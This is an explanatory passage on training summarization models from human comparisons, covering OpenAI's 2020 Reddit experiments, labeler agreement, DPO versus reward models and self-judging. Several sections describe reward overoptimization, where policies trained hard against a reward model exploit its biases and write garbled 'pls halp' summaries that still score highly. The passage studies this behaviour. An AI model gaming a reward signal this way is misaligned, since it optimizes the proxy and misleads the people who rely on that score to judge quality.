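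Ziegler and colleagues proposed asking labelers to describe a summary's problems or suggest a correction, instead of choosing between summaries. Two labelers who disagree about the worst flaw may still agree that each has found a real one, so careless work would be easier to spot. For their next experiment, the OpenAI researchers kept comparisons but collected them in large batches, from labelers they trained themselves and paid by the hour.

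## Reddit posts, 2020: comparisons beat imitation

In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues used much larger models than the 2019 team and collected 64,832 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. Their smaller model, with 1.3 billion parameters, learned to write summaries that labelers preferred to the posters' own 61% of the time. A model ten times as large that had only imitated the posters' summaries reached 43%.

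### A task that people can check

Summarization suited the experiment because there is no formula for a summary's quality and because, as Stiennon and colleagues point out, mistakes do little harm and are easy to see. Anyone can catch an invented fact by reading the post. The researchers expected more capable systems to make subtler mistakes with worse consequences. The experiment therefore tested learning from judgments where judging is fairly easy, so its success is only weak evidence about tasks where judging is hard.

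"Learning to summarize from human feedback" trained its models on Reddit posts instead of the usual CNN/DailyMail articles because copying works too well on news. Labelers preferred a news article's first three sentences to its reference summary. They also gave T5, a model trained to imitate the references, a higher average rating than the references. If three copied sentences can beat a perfect imitation of the references, there is little room to show that a new training method is better.

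Text copied from a Reddit post makes a poor summary of it. One poster had two jobs and forgot to give one boss her schedule from the other job, so she had no shifts that week. She asked how to make amends. A labeler gave the poster's own summary 6 out of 7. The post's opening lines, which covered her age, her boss's age and the two jobs, got 3, and its title got 2.

The references were the "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read") summaries that Reddit users often add to a long post. The researchers started with about 3 million posts and removed duplicates, posts of more than 512 tokens, and posts from forums that the general public would struggle to follow. They trained and tested the imitation models only on posts whose summaries had 24 to 48 tokens, so that differences in length would matter less. That left 123,169 posts, and they held out about 5% for testing. Around two-thirds of the posts were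 about relationships, so the range of topics was narrow.

### Rounds of comparison and training

The models resembled GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model from that year. The researchers first trained each one to imitate the posters' summaries. They then sampled summaries from the models they had, sent pairs to labelers to compare in large batches, and retrained the reward model on all the comparisons collected so far. The first reward model was trained on about 10,800 comparisons, and the last on about six times as many. Finally, the researchers trained the policy with reinforcement learning, penalizing it for drifting away from the imitation model.

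KL distance, a standard measure of this drift, is the average of log(p_new / p_old) over the summaries that the new policy writes. The final distance was 18 for the 1.3-billion-parameter model and 14 for the 6.7-billion-parameter model. Spread over 48 tokens, a distance of 14 means the policy is typically about 1.3 times as likely as the imitation model to write each token it chooses. With β at 0.05, the larger model's average penalty was 0.7 points.

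Reinforcement learning for the larger model took about 320 GPU-days (a GPU-day is the work one GPU, the type of chip used for this training, does in a day), and the comparisons took thousands of hours of labelers' time.

### What labelers preferred

The larger feedback model did better than the smaller one. Labelers preferred its summaries to the references about 70% of the time, partly because they tended to choose longer summaries. OpenAI reports that this led the models to write summaries as long as the limit allowed. To adjust for length, the researchers fitted a statistical model that predicts a labeler's choice from which system wrote each summary and the summaries' relative lengths. With the lengths set equal, the preference for the larger model over the references fell to 65%. Length explained about a third of the larger model's advantage over an imitation model of the same size.

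Labelers also rated summaries from 1 to 7 for accuracy, coverage of the important points, coherence and overall quality. The feedback models improved on all four, most on coverage. The larger one got a perfect overall score 45% of the time, compared with 20% for the imitation model of the same size and 23% for the references.

Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, later repeated the experiment with openly available models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters, running each training stage with four random seeds. Training on comparisons again improved the summaries, and larger models again did better. The method therefore doesn't depend on anything private to OpenAI. But a language model, GPT-3.5, judged the summaries, so the repetition does not independently confirm what people prefer.

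Stiennon and colleagues also tried their Reddit models on news articles, without further training. The table shows the summaries' average length and rating.

| Summaries of news articles | Characters | Rating out of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation model, trained on Reddit, 6.7 billion | 127 | 4.41 |
| Feedback model, trained on Reddit, 6.7 billion | 175 | 5.25 |
| Imitation model, trained on news, 6.7 billion | 300 | 5.40 |
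| References | 314 | 5.54 |
| T5, trained on news, 11 billion | 316 | 5.92 |
| First three sentences | 475 | 6.23 |

The feedback model nearly matched a model of the same size trained on news, though its summaries were only a little over half as long. This is good evidence that the comparisons taught it something about summarizing in general, beyond how people write about their relationships. OpenAI went further, claiming that labelers rated the model's news summaries above the references once length was controlled for. That claim requires a long extrapolation, because the model wrote almost nothing as long as a typical reference. The references were 139 characters longer on average, and the lengths of the model's summaries had a standard deviation of only 30.

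### How labelers judged

Before they saw the post, labelers read each summary and wrote down what they took it to mean. Then they compared the two summaries, marking on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one was better. Reading the summary first exposes ambiguities that someone who already knows the story would resolve without noticing. In one post, a 20-year-old man who had had a girlfriend for three years was about to go on his first ever date. His own summary began "First date after 3 years in a relationship", and someone who reads that first may well think he is dating again after a breakup.

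OpenAI hired about 80 contractors. During a paid training round, the researchers explained some of their own choices, and they kept only contractors who worked fast enough and agreed with them often enough. Contractors could later ask questions in a shared chat room or on video calls. The researchers dropped the weakest performers and kept checking agreement, which would be 50% if choices were random. Stiennon and colleagues report agreement for several kinds of comparison.

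| Who agreed with whom | On which comparisons | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Labelers with researchers | Summaries by the small imitation model | 77% |
| Researchers with each other | Summaries by the small imitation model | 73% |
| Labelers with researchers | All training data (estimate) | 73% |
| Labelers with each other | All training data | 72% |
| Researchers with each other | Hardest pairs | about 65% |
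| Researchers with each other | Easiest pairs | about 80% |
| Researchers with each other | Pairs they had discussed | about 95% |

The hardest pairs were two varied samples from the same feedback model. The easiest set a sample from an imitation model against the reference.

In the experiment, taking the majority vote of three labelers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, close to what we would expect if people made independent mistakes. If every pair of summaries has a right answer and each person independently picks it about 83% of the time, two people will agree 72% of the time, and a majority of three will agree with a fourth about 78% of the time. Most of the labelers' disagreements with the researchers therefore look like individual slips or differences of taste. In 2019, by contrast, labelers seemed to share a standard of their own, which a majority vote could not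 have corrected.

The labelers' agreement with the researchers doesn't prove that their shared standard was right, because the researchers had selected and trained the labelers to agree with them. The 95% figure has a similar limit. Discussion can improve accuracy by revealing a false claim that one person missed, but it can also lead two people to settle on a convention about whether omissions are worse than small errors.

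The researchers usually collected one judgment per pair so that they could cover more pairs. Noisy judgments were still useful. Discarding the comparisons in which labelers had expressed low confidence made the reward model less accurate, and removing the labelers who agreed least with the researchers did not help either.

### Four votes to three

Some pairs have no clear answer. Stiennon and colleagues give the example of a woman who was anxious about shopping for a wedding dress. Her mother had left when she was 14, and she feared that trying on dresses would make her cry and that her future mother-in-law, who was coming along, would take offense. She was also struggling to get her bridal party together. The two summaries were:

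- A: "I'm having doubts about whether or not to try on wedding dresses", followed by a sentence about doubts over the bridal party.
- B: a single sentence predicting that she will become a "blubbering baby" and offend her mother-in-law.

Four labelers chose A and three chose B. The researchers considered A inaccurate because the woman never says she is unsure about trying on dresses. They considered B accurate but thought it missed the essence of the post. In their instructions, they put essence first and accuracy third, but also told labelers there were no strict rules for trading one off against the other, so either choice is defensible.

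A four-to-three split corresponds to a 57% chance that a labeler picks A, or a difference of about 0.29 between the two scores. If only one labeler had judged the pair, the training data would have recorded only a win for whichever summary that labeler chose. A comparison also hides what the two summaries have in common. Neither mentions the missing mother, which is the reason for the woman's fear, and the model can't learn about that omission from a choice between A and B.

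### The missing baseline

The imitation models learned from summaries that Reddit users had already written, at no cost to OpenAI. The feedback models started with the same summaries and then learned from careful judgments, which labelers trained by the researchers spent thousands of hours making. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge that a fair test would have required labelers to spend similar hours writing good summaries for another model to imitate. The researchers didn't collect those summaries because doing so was too expensive.

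The 61% and 43% figures therefore show that the judgments added something that a tenfold increase in model size did not. They don't show that an hour of judging teaches a model more than an hour of writing. The gain could come from the comparisons themselves, from the trained labelers' care, or from labelers judging the models' own mistakes.

The labor spent on the 64,832 comparisons could have gone to writing summaries instead. Each thousand hours of that labor works out to just under a minute per comparison. Freelance writers in a later study of news summaries needed 12 to 15 minutes per article, so a thousand hours would have produced roughly 4,000 to 5,000 summaries. If the comparisons took 3,000 hours, the same time would have produced 12,000 to 15,000 professional demonstrations, and possibly more, since Reddit posts are short. Nobody knows whether a model trained on those would have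 performed worse than the feedback model. OpenAI later timed labelers on passages from novels and found that comparing was faster than writing, but that measures how long each label takes, not how much a model learns from it.

Collecting more comparisons also brings diminishing returns. Doubling the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, while doubling the model's size raised it by 1.8. If that trend continued, gaining five more points from data alone would require more than 20 times as many comparisons.

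Stiennon and colleagues argued that learning from judgments should have its greatest advantage when good demonstrations take exceptional skill or time. They may be right, but summarizing a Reddit post doesn't require exceptional skill or time.

### A low bar

Labelers gave the Reddit reference summaries a perfect score less than a quarter of the time. Posters know more than their posts contain, and some of that knowledge ends up in their summaries. One young man asked whether a girl he had taken out a few times liked him the way he liked her. In his summary he wrote that "Feelings were obviously mutual", and a labeler gave it 4 out of 7 for accuracy. OpenAI conceded that its models had probably not reached human-level performance, because the references were not the best that people could write.

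For *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization* (2023), Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues set a more demanding standard by hiring six freelance writers with experience writing blog posts or product descriptions. They paid the writers $4 for each summary of about 50 words. The writers summarized 100 articles from CNN/DailyMail and XSUM, a dataset of BBC news that uses each article's opening sentence as its reference summary. Crowd workers then rated a sample of the results. The table compares the writers' summaries with the original references and with summaries by Instruct Davinci, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. Faithfulness is the average of yes-or-no judgments, and the other two scores are out of 5.

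| Summaries | Faithfulness | Coherence | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance writers | 0.93 | 4.39 | 4.26 |
| Instruct Davinci | 0.98 | 4.26 | 4.40 |
| Original references | 0.64 | 3.59 | 3.45 |

A model can easily beat references like these without being better than a competent writer. Poor references are also poor examples for a model to learn from. When Zhang and colleagues gave Instruct Davinci five XSUM references as examples, its faithfulness on that dataset fell from 0.97 to 0.77. This supports the suspicion that the imitation models of 2020 did worse because the references they imitated were poor.

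Six people judged 100 pairs of summaries, each with one by a writer and one by Instruct Davinci, without knowing which was the model's. Overall, they liked the writers' and the model's summaries equally, but they hardly agreed with each other. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.07 on which summary was better and 0.32 on which contained more facts. When both summaries are good, the choice seems to depend mostly on taste.

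One of the six had also written summaries for the study. Like the other writers, this person paraphrased heavily, but 57% of the time they preferred the model's summaries, which copied much more from the source. With 100 pairs, that could easily be chance, though it is still surprising that the writer showed no preference for the writers' own style. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people may want different things when choosing than when writing, and that learning from feedback may benefit from the difference. If so, comparisons would beat demonstrations partly because they record what readers like, whether or not judging is easier than writing.

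### Too much training against the judge

Stiennon and colleagues next tested how far they could train a policy toward high reward-model scores before those scores stopped matching labelers' preferences. They trained several policies against an earlier version of their smaller reward model, with a weaker drift penalty each time, and had labelers compare each policy's summaries with the references. A little training improved the summaries. With more training, the reward model kept predicting improvement while labelers liked the summaries less, and eventually its scores were negatively correlated with the labelers' preferences.

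According to OpenAI, the best summaries had about the same predicted reward as the top 1% of references. The reward model was trained on few human summaries that scored higher, so its predictions beyond that point were mostly guesswork.

The garbled summary about the 28-year-old who wanted to take up gymnastics came from a policy at a KL distance of 250. Averaged over 48 tokens, this means each token was typically about 180 times as likely under that policy as under the imitation model, compared with 1.3 times for the final policy. The KL-250 policy's summaries followed a single template. For a tenant whose landlord had not repaired the fridge, it wrote that the "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair", then mentioned an unspecified "compromise offer", added some abuse and ended with "pls halp". The summaries still gave the rough gist of each post.

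Known biases in the reward models may explain some of this. The researchers took reference summaries from a Reddit forum for embarrassing stories, where people aren't asking for advice, and added "What should I do?" to them. The smaller reward model preferred the version with the added question about two-thirds of the time. Most of its training posts did ask for advice, so a plea for help at the end was usually a sign of a good summary, and "pls halp" looks like an extreme result of the same bias. The larger reward model usually preferred the version without the question, but it undervalued brevity. When a labeler had improved a summary by shortening it, other labelers preferred the new version 76% of the time and the reward model only 66%.

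Selecting summaries by ROUGE stopped improving them sooner than selecting by the reward models did, and at a much lower level of quality. The researchers compared the two using best-of-N selection, which requires no training. An imitation model generated N summaries of a post, and the researchers kept the one that ROUGE or a reward model scored highest. They tried values of N up to 2,048.

### What a noisy judge can gain

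Best-of-N selection is simple enough to work out exactly in an idealized case. Suppose that the true quality of summaries and the judge's scores both follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that together they form the standard two-variable version with correlation ρ. Then the quality of each summary splits into two parts:

quality = ρ × score + noise.

The noise is independent of the score, so choosing the highest score does nothing to select for good or bad noise, and its average in the chosen summary is zero. The expected gain over a random summary is therefore

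gain = ρ × (expected maximum of N scores).

*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (Reddy and Karmakar, 2026) gives this proof. With N = 16, the expected maximum is 1.77 standard deviations. A perfect judge (ρ = 1) gains the full 1.77, and a judge with ρ = 0.5 gains 0.88.

Losing half the gain means wasting most of the sixteen summaries, because a perfect judge would gain almost as much as the weaker judge does, 0.85, by choosing from only three. For the weaker judge to gain 1.77, the model would have to write nearly 3,000 summaries per post. In this range, a somewhat better judge helps far more than a longer list of candidates.

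But the formula predicts that a larger N always helps a little, however noisy the judge, as long as ρ is above zero. The garbled summaries show that with real judges a larger N can hurt, because their errors are larger on some summaries than on others. Suppose a judge is perfect except that it gives the highest possible score to 1 summary in 100, and that these summaries are 2 standard deviations worse than average. Among 16 candidates, there is a 15% chance of at least one such summary, and the chosen summary is still on average about 1.2 standard deviations better than one picked at random. Among 200 candidates, the chance is 87%, and the chosen summary is on average about 1.4 standard deviations worse. An ordinary accuracy test would barely reveal the problem, because the judge scores about 99% of summaries correctly.

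*Whether or Where?* (2026) shows that the outcome of best-of-N depends only on the average true quality at each rank of the judge's scores. With 16 candidates, the winner ranks on average at about the 94th percentile of everything the model might write. With 1,000 candidates, it ranks at the 99.9th, so the outcome depends on whether the texts the judge scores in the top thousandth are actually good.

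This is also why the correlation can mislead in either direction. Reddy and Karmakar tested a crude judge that assessed short computer programs by which instructions they contained, without running them. Its correlation with the truth was about 0.50, but with 4,096 candidates it achieved only 32% of what a perfect judge would. In a smaller version of the test, quality rose until there were about 512 candidates and then fell. Language models judging real programming tasks had a correlation of only about 0.12 but still achieved 74% with 32 candidates, because they were good at recognizing the best ones. These are small experiments in a recent preprint, on code instead of summaries, but the mechanism doesn't depend on the subject.

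### How quality rises and falls

Measuring this decline with people is expensive because every point on the curve needs many fresh comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) replaced the people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, whose scores counted as the truth. The gold model made 100,000 comparisons between answers to a wide range of written instructions. The researchers trained reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these comparisons, then optimized against each one while tracking the gold score.

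With d as the square root of the KL distance, two formulas fitted the results:

best-of-N: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × log d).

Here α and β are constants fitted to each reward model and method (this β is unrelated to the drift penalty). Roughly, α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how strongly errors reduce it. For best-of-N, quality peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls back to its starting level at twice that d, which is four times the KL distance. If α were 1 and β were 0.2, for example, quality would peak with about 1,400 candidates, at 1.25 standard deviations above the starting point. Under reinforcement learning, quality declines more gradually and returns to its starting level at about 7.4 times the KL distance of the peak.

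Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data with up to 1,000 candidates, then checked that it also predicted the results with 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so they withstood more optimization. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size did little better than chance. As *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out, Gao and colleagues found no clean law for the amount of data. Such a law would help people budget for labelers.

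The pattern also appears in methods without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fitted policies trained directly on comparisons, with quality measured by GPT-4's preferences.

Gao and colleagues explain the curves by two kinds of error. Ordinary noise makes quality rise more slowly than the score, as in the calculation with ρ. The fall in quality comes mostly from answers unlike any in the reward model's training data, where its rules of thumb stop working. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the model will keep rewarding extra length well after it stops helping.

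In their experiments, the drift penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. Policies trained with and without it had the same gold score at the same KL distance, though the researchers warned that this might depend on their settings. Collecting new comparisons during training should help more. If researchers split the training into k rounds and train a new reward model for each, the formula predicts an extra gain of β × d × log k, assuming α and β stay the same from round to round. Stiennon and colleagues had collected their comparisons in such rounds.

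The gold judge in these experiments is right by definition, so the curves measure only how far a reward model departs from the judge it learned from. Gao and colleagues name a second source of error, which they could not measure. Labelers may choose answers that only appear to be what they want, as with the robot hand that seemed to grasp an object. New comparisons from the same labelers would repeat that error. Readers could see that the gymnastics summary was bad without checking it against the post, but they would have to check to catch one false detail in a fluent summary.

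## The same Reddit data in 2025: is a judge easier to learn than a writer?

Training a policy through a reward model usually works better than fitting it directly to the same comparisons. Swamy and colleagues used data from OpenAI's 2020 Reddit experiment to investigate why. They concluded that a model probably needs less data to learn to judge summaries than to learn to write them. This could be true even if people found judging as hard as writing.

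### Why the detour should not help

A reward model cannot add information to the comparisons it learned from. Scoring new summaries from the policy adds none either, because the scores still come from the same comparisons.

The usual way to skip the reward model is direct preference optimization (DPO), a method from 2023. It treats the policy as its own judge. If training has made a summary more probable than it was under the imitation model, DPO counts that as a higher score:

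implied score = β × log(p_new / p_old).

DPO puts these implied scores into the logistic rule that reward models use, then adjusts the policy to make the labelers' choices as likely as possible.

Suppose labelers pick summary A over summary B 62% of the time, which corresponds to a score difference of 0.5. With β at 0.05, the value Swamy and colleagues used, DPO fits this by multiplying the policy's odds of writing A instead of B by e^(0.5/0.05), or about 22,000.

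The longer route gives the same answer. A reward model learns to score A 0.5 higher than B. Reinforcement learning then maximizes the score minus the drift penalty. The best policy multiplies each summary's old probability by e^(score/β), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1, so A's odds against B rise by a factor of about 22,000.

Swamy and colleagues prove that the two routes lead to the same policy when three conditions hold. The reward models and the policies must be able to express exactly the same scoring rules, training must find the best fit, and the model must be able to represent the resulting policy. The proof holds for any number of comparisons, so a shortage of data alone cannot explain why one route does better.

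### Same comparisons, different results

The researchers used Pythia, a family of openly available language models, in sizes from 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters. They first trained the models to imitate the Reddit reference summaries. The public release of the comparisons includes about 93,000 for training, more than the 64,832 in the 2020 paper. Each reward model started from the same imitation model as the policy and learned from the same comparisons.

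"Offline" DPO trained the policy on the labelers' original pairs. For "online" DPO, the policy wrote 25 new summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and DPO trained on the highest- and lowest-ranked summaries. Both versions used the same algorithm, settings, and number of training steps. OpenAI's GPT-4o then judged the resulting summaries on 600 test posts.

Online training outperformed offline training, and its lead stayed at roughly 10 to 12 percentage points as the researchers cut the data to smaller and smaller fractions. An online round also improved a policy that had already been trained offline, although nobody had supplied any new judgments. That extra round helped the policy better meet the original training goal of fitting the comparisons without drifting too far, so the lead was not just a quirk of how GPT-4o judges.

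Swamy and colleagues tested several simpler explanations that other researchers had proposed. One was that extra examples might make training easier even when they carry no new information, just as filling in more squares makes a sudoku easier even when it already has only one solution. But nearly tripling the number of posts in the online round barely improved the summaries. Another was that online methods might keep the policy closer to the imitation model, but here both versions used the same penalty for moving away from it.

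Varied data might also help reward models more than it helps policies, and the 2020 comparisons covered summaries from many models. So the researchers made a narrower dataset in which the imitation model wrote every summary and GPT-4o chose the better one in each comparison. A round of online training still improved the offline-trained policy.

Another result from that experiment is harder to reconcile with Swamy and colleagues' eventual answer. When online training started from the imitation model, it only matched offline training. They were not surprised, because the online round only replaced GPT-4o's labels with the reward model's on similar summaries. But if a judge is easier to learn than a writer, the reward model should have given online training an advantage here as well. The tie suggests that part of online training's usual lead comes from training a model on its own summaries,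 which offline training doesn't normally do.

Reward models were better judges than policies. A standard reward model predicted held-out human choices more accurately than DPO's implied scores did, and it was better at picking the best of many new summaries. The reward model's better judgment could account for the lead, but it itself needs explaining, since both judges started from the same model and learned from the same data.

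### Scoring a finished text and choosing the next word

Swamy and colleagues explain it by the difference between judging and writing, using a maze as an example. A model that judges finished routes only has to learn that good ones reach the goal without crossing a wall. To find a route itself, it has to learn the best direction at every point, so its training examples have to cover the whole maze.

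A reward model likewise scores a finished summary, while a policy has to choose each word before it has written the rest. The value of a possible next word depends on every summary that could follow it. Leaving out the drift penalty and setting β to 1, the formula is

value of a word = log(sum of e^score over all summaries that continue from it),

and the best policy picks each word with a probability proportional to e^value. Suppose a summary can start with "My" or "I". Two summaries can follow "My", with scores of 2 and 0, and two can follow "I", each with a score of 1. The values are 2.13 and 1.69, so the policy starts with "My" 61% of the time, even though the average score is the same after either word.

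Real summaries have too many possible continuations to list, so getting a good policy from a reward model takes reinforcement learning. A policy's implied score can be computed with just a logarithm, as in DPO's formula. But that score depends on the probability the policy gives each word, so a model that learns to judge this way is also learning to write.

The hypothesis also assumes that neural networks tend to learn simple functions from less data, even when they are large enough to represent complicated ones. Many researchers have observed this, though they disagree about the cause. If the assumption holds here, training a reward model finds a fairly simple scoring rule. Reinforcement learning then has to search only the policies that are best under some simple rule, whereas offline DPO searches all policies, including many that fit the comparisons but would not be best under any such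 rule.

The hypothesis can therefore hold despite the proof that the two routes agree, because that proof assumes both routes search the same set. Swamy and colleagues also prove, under further assumptions, that the routes would agree again if offline training were limited to the smaller set. They know of no practical way to impose that limit except by training a reward model first.

### Tests where writing is no harder

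The researchers looked for evidence that judging these summaries is simpler than writing them by having reward models of different sizes pick the best of many summaries. Reward models much smaller than the policy picked about as well as ones the same size as the policy, and much larger ones were not clearly better.

This is weaker evidence than it seems. In 2020, doubling the size of a reward model raised its accuracy on this kind of data by about 1.8 percentage points. At that rate, the largest Pythia model would be about 4 points more accurate than the smallest. The difference may not have shown up partly because the policies sampled their summaries at a very low temperature, which makes a model stick closely to its most probable words. If the summaries are much alike, a better judge will improve the choice very little.

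If the researchers' hypothesis is right, training through a reward model should stop helping on a task where writing is about as simple as judging. They tested this on two such tasks.

In one experiment, the models wrote two-word summaries. GPT-4o wrote and ranked the training examples, because no human comparisons of two-word summaries existed. A model writing so few words hardly needs to plan ahead. If the summary were a single word, the value of each word would just be its score, so a model that could score every possible answer could also write the best one. As predicted, an online round improved the offline policy by at most about 1 percentage point, measured on 6,000 posts.

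The other test made judging harder. The researchers ranked summaries by ROUGE-L, the word-overlap score, using the summary that labelers had preferred for each post as the reference. A reward model receives only the post and the new summary, so it could predict ROUGE-L exactly only if it had memorized the reference for every post. A model that had memorized the references could also get a perfect score by writing them out, so judging is no simpler than writing in this test. Online training brought no improvement. A second pass of offline training did raise ROUGE-L slightly, so the policy had not reached its limit.

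Both results came out as predicted, and few hypotheses about this lead have been tested so specifically. But each change affected more than the relative difficulty of judging and writing. Two-word summaries can't differ as much in quality, so any method would have had less to gain. In the ROUGE-L test, a reward model that cannot see the reference will score new summaries inaccurately, and nearly every theory predicts that training with an inaccurate reward model gives poor results.

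The lead is also steady across dataset sizes, but if it comes from needing less data, it should shrink as data becomes plentiful and vanish once there is enough to determine the best policy completely. Swamy and colleagues suggest that the full dataset is still far too small for that. This is possible, but it means the experiment could not have counted against their explanation.

They claim only that, of the hypotheses they considered, theirs has the least evidence against it. The experiments cover one task and fairly small models, and GPT-4o did most of the judging. The comparisons also measure what a neural network can learn from a fixed set of judgments, whether or not those judgments are right. If labelers had preferred a plausible falsehood, a reward model might have learned that preference very efficiently.

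### A model that can judge but not write

In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) also found that reward models usually judge better than DPO's implied scores. But they reject the idea that having to learn to write good answers makes a DPO model a worse judge.

Their counterexample uses the round-trip problem that Leike and colleagues had offered as an analogy, in which a valid trip visits every town on a map exactly once. They trained models with 1 billion parameters on pairs of proposed trips, one valid and one not. On new maps, the DPO model's implied scores ranked the valid trip higher 99.3% of the time, compared with 98.0% for a standard reward model. But when asked to produce a trip itself, the DPO model never gave a valid one, even for maps it had trained on.

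This is possible because an implied score measures how much a probability has changed, and a probability can rise a lot and still be tiny. Razin and colleagues prove that a policy can score every correct answer above every wrong one by a margin δ while its chance of writing a correct answer grows by at most a factor of e^(δ/β). If that chance starts at one in a trillion and δ/β is 5, it grows at most about 150-fold, so it stays below one in a billion.

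They blame the specific words in the training examples instead. Raising the probability of one good answer may not raise the probability of another with the same meaning but different words, and may even lower it. In a small test, they trained models to prefer answers that agreed with a statement over answers that disagreed. When they reworded the answers, standard reward models were still right every time, while DPO's implied scores were right only about 2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

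The pattern was less extreme with ordinary chat data. Standard reward models did better on paraphrased and translated answers, but DPO's implied scores did as well or better when the subject changed to math or code. If judging were generally easier to learn than writing, we would not expect that reversal.

Razin and colleagues attribute the idea they reject to other papers and cite Swamy and colleagues only for the difference in accuracy. Their result still undermines the 2025 argument's claim that DPO judges less well because its implied scores are harder to learn, but it is less of a problem for the conclusion about writing. A policy that ranks trips almost perfectly but can't produce one shows how badly learning from comparisons can fail to teach a model to write. Reinforcement learning might not have helped, though, because if the model never writes a valid trip, the judge has none to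 pick.

### Models that choose among their own answers

In these experiments, the judge learned from labels. A language model can also judge without any further training, if someone asks it to grade its own answers. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured how much a model gains this way. Each model wrote 128 answers to a question and graded them, and the researchers kept only those with high grades. They defined the gap as

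gap = accuracy of the answers kept − accuracy of all the answers.

This is narrower than the evaluation–generation gap because it measures how useful a judge is with a particular writer. It can be zero even with a perfect judge if the writer always gives the same answer. It also depended heavily on the task for three models from Alibaba's Qwen-2 family. The trivia figures come from the more successful of two grading rules, and the gains are in percentage points.

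| Model size (parameters) | Trivia: accuracy | Trivia: gain | Sudoku: accuracy | Sudoku: gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 13.9% | 0.0 | 0.6% | 0.0 |
| 7 billion | 29.1% | 0.8 | 2.1% | −0.1 |
| 72 billion | 41.5% | 0.3 | 8.8% | 17.0 |

The models gained almost nothing on trivia. A model that doesn't know who wrote a book usually can't tell whether a proposed author is right, so judging takes the same knowledge as answering. Summaries are different because a judge can check a doubtful claim against the source.

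Sudoku is hard to solve but easy to check, and the puzzles in this study were only four squares by four. Yet only the largest models could check their own solutions well enough to benefit. Self-checking raised the largest Qwen-2 model's accuracy from about 9% to 26%. Song and colleagues suspect that most models had seen many examples of checking math during training but few of checking sudoku. The result shows that an easy way to check an answer helps only if the judge can carry it out, though the size at which self-checking starts to work has probably changed, since the models date from 2024 or earlier.

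On math problems, the smallest models could not improve their answers by grading them. Among larger models, those trained with more computation achieved a larger share of the possible improvement, at least with the more reliable grading methods. When one model graded another's answers, a stronger judge increased the gain and a stronger writer reduced it, because a better writer's mistakes are harder to spot. The gain may therefore shrink if writers improve faster than judges.

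Song and colleagues also trained models on the answers they had kept, then repeated the process. The gain fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, and the answers became less varied. The models may have been discarding correct but unusual answers.

### Training on a model's own taste in stories

Stories, like summaries, don't have right answers the way math problems and sudoku do. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model can choose better stories than it usually writes. They had Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters write several stories for the same prompt, compare every pair and choose the best one. GPT-5.2, a much stronger model, preferred the chosen stories to the models' ordinary ones. This preference grew with the number of stories to choose from and was stronger for the 8-billion-parameter model.

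For a choice between two stories, they prove that the average gain in quality is a product:

gain = (average difference in quality between two stories) × (judge's accuracy − 1/2).

Here, accuracy gives more weight to pairs that differ more in quality. If two stories differ by an average of 0.2 on a quality scale from 0 to 1, and the judge picks the better one 70% of the time, the gain over picking at random is 0.2 × (0.7 − 0.5) = 0.04. The gain is zero if the stories are all equally good or the judge is guessing, and negative if the judge tends to prefer the worse story, which can happen once training exploits the judge's weaknesses.

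Motwani and colleagues then used the model's own choices to train it. For each prompt, the 4-billion-parameter model wrote eight stories, and a frozen copy of the original model compared them in pairs. A story's reward was the share of its comparisons that it won. The judge considered one criterion at a time, starting with whether the story followed the prompt. The researchers added a new criterion every 100 training steps, up to 13, and gave the newest one half the weight. They chose that interval because, in training on a single criterion, the stories kept improving on that criterion, but their overall quality peaked after about 100 steps and then fell.

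Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories and preferred the trained model's story to the original model's 70.5% of the time. All three agreed on 70.8% of the comparisons. If each had independently favored the trained model at that rate, they would have agreed on only about 38%, so they were clearly responding to differences between the stories. AI judges mostly agreed with the annotators, though not consistently. Claude 4.5 Opus preferred the trained model's stories in 59.2% of direct comparisons, but gave them a slightly lower average score when grading against a list of criteria, 40.0 out of 100 compared with 40.8 for the original model's.

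The model improved without human comparisons or a stronger teacher, although the researchers did supply the 13 criteria. This is good evidence that a model can recognize better stories than it usually writes. We can't infer from it how much data a model needs to learn to judge stories, because the judge learned nothing during the experiment.

The annotators compared the trained model only with the original model, so we can't tell from their 70.5% which part of the method helped. On a test judged by GPT-5.2, the full method beat the original model 73.9% of the time. A version that compared stories in pairs but used all the criteria from the start reached 69.6%, and one that graded each story separately against the full list reached 57.5%. During training with separate grades, the reward kept rising after the stories stopped improving, and one story had a string of stray symbols mid-sentence.

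## Whole books: when checking a summary means reading the source

A labeler can read a Reddit post in a couple of minutes and then judge several summaries of it. A novel takes more than a working day to read, so judging one summary of it takes almost as long as writing one. Wu and colleagues, six of whom had also worked on the 2020 Reddit experiment, looked for a way to train a model to summarize books without asking labelers to read each book.

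### Almost all of the cost is reading

Their labelers took over 12 hours on average to read a full book, and over an hour more to write a summary of it. Even if comparing two finished summaries took no time, judging would take about 8% less time than writing (12 hours instead of 13). On the short passages they also worked on, judging took 38% less time.

Comparing many summaries of one book would spread the 12 hours of reading over more judgments, but a model would learn some of the same things from each. Wu and colleagues estimated that a full-book summary takes a labeler over 50 times as long as one of the short tasks they used instead. In the time their labelers would need for 100,000 short demonstrations and comparisons, they could summarize at most 2,000 books. Researchers can also collect summaries from online study guides, but existing collections typically covered only a few hundred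 well-known books.

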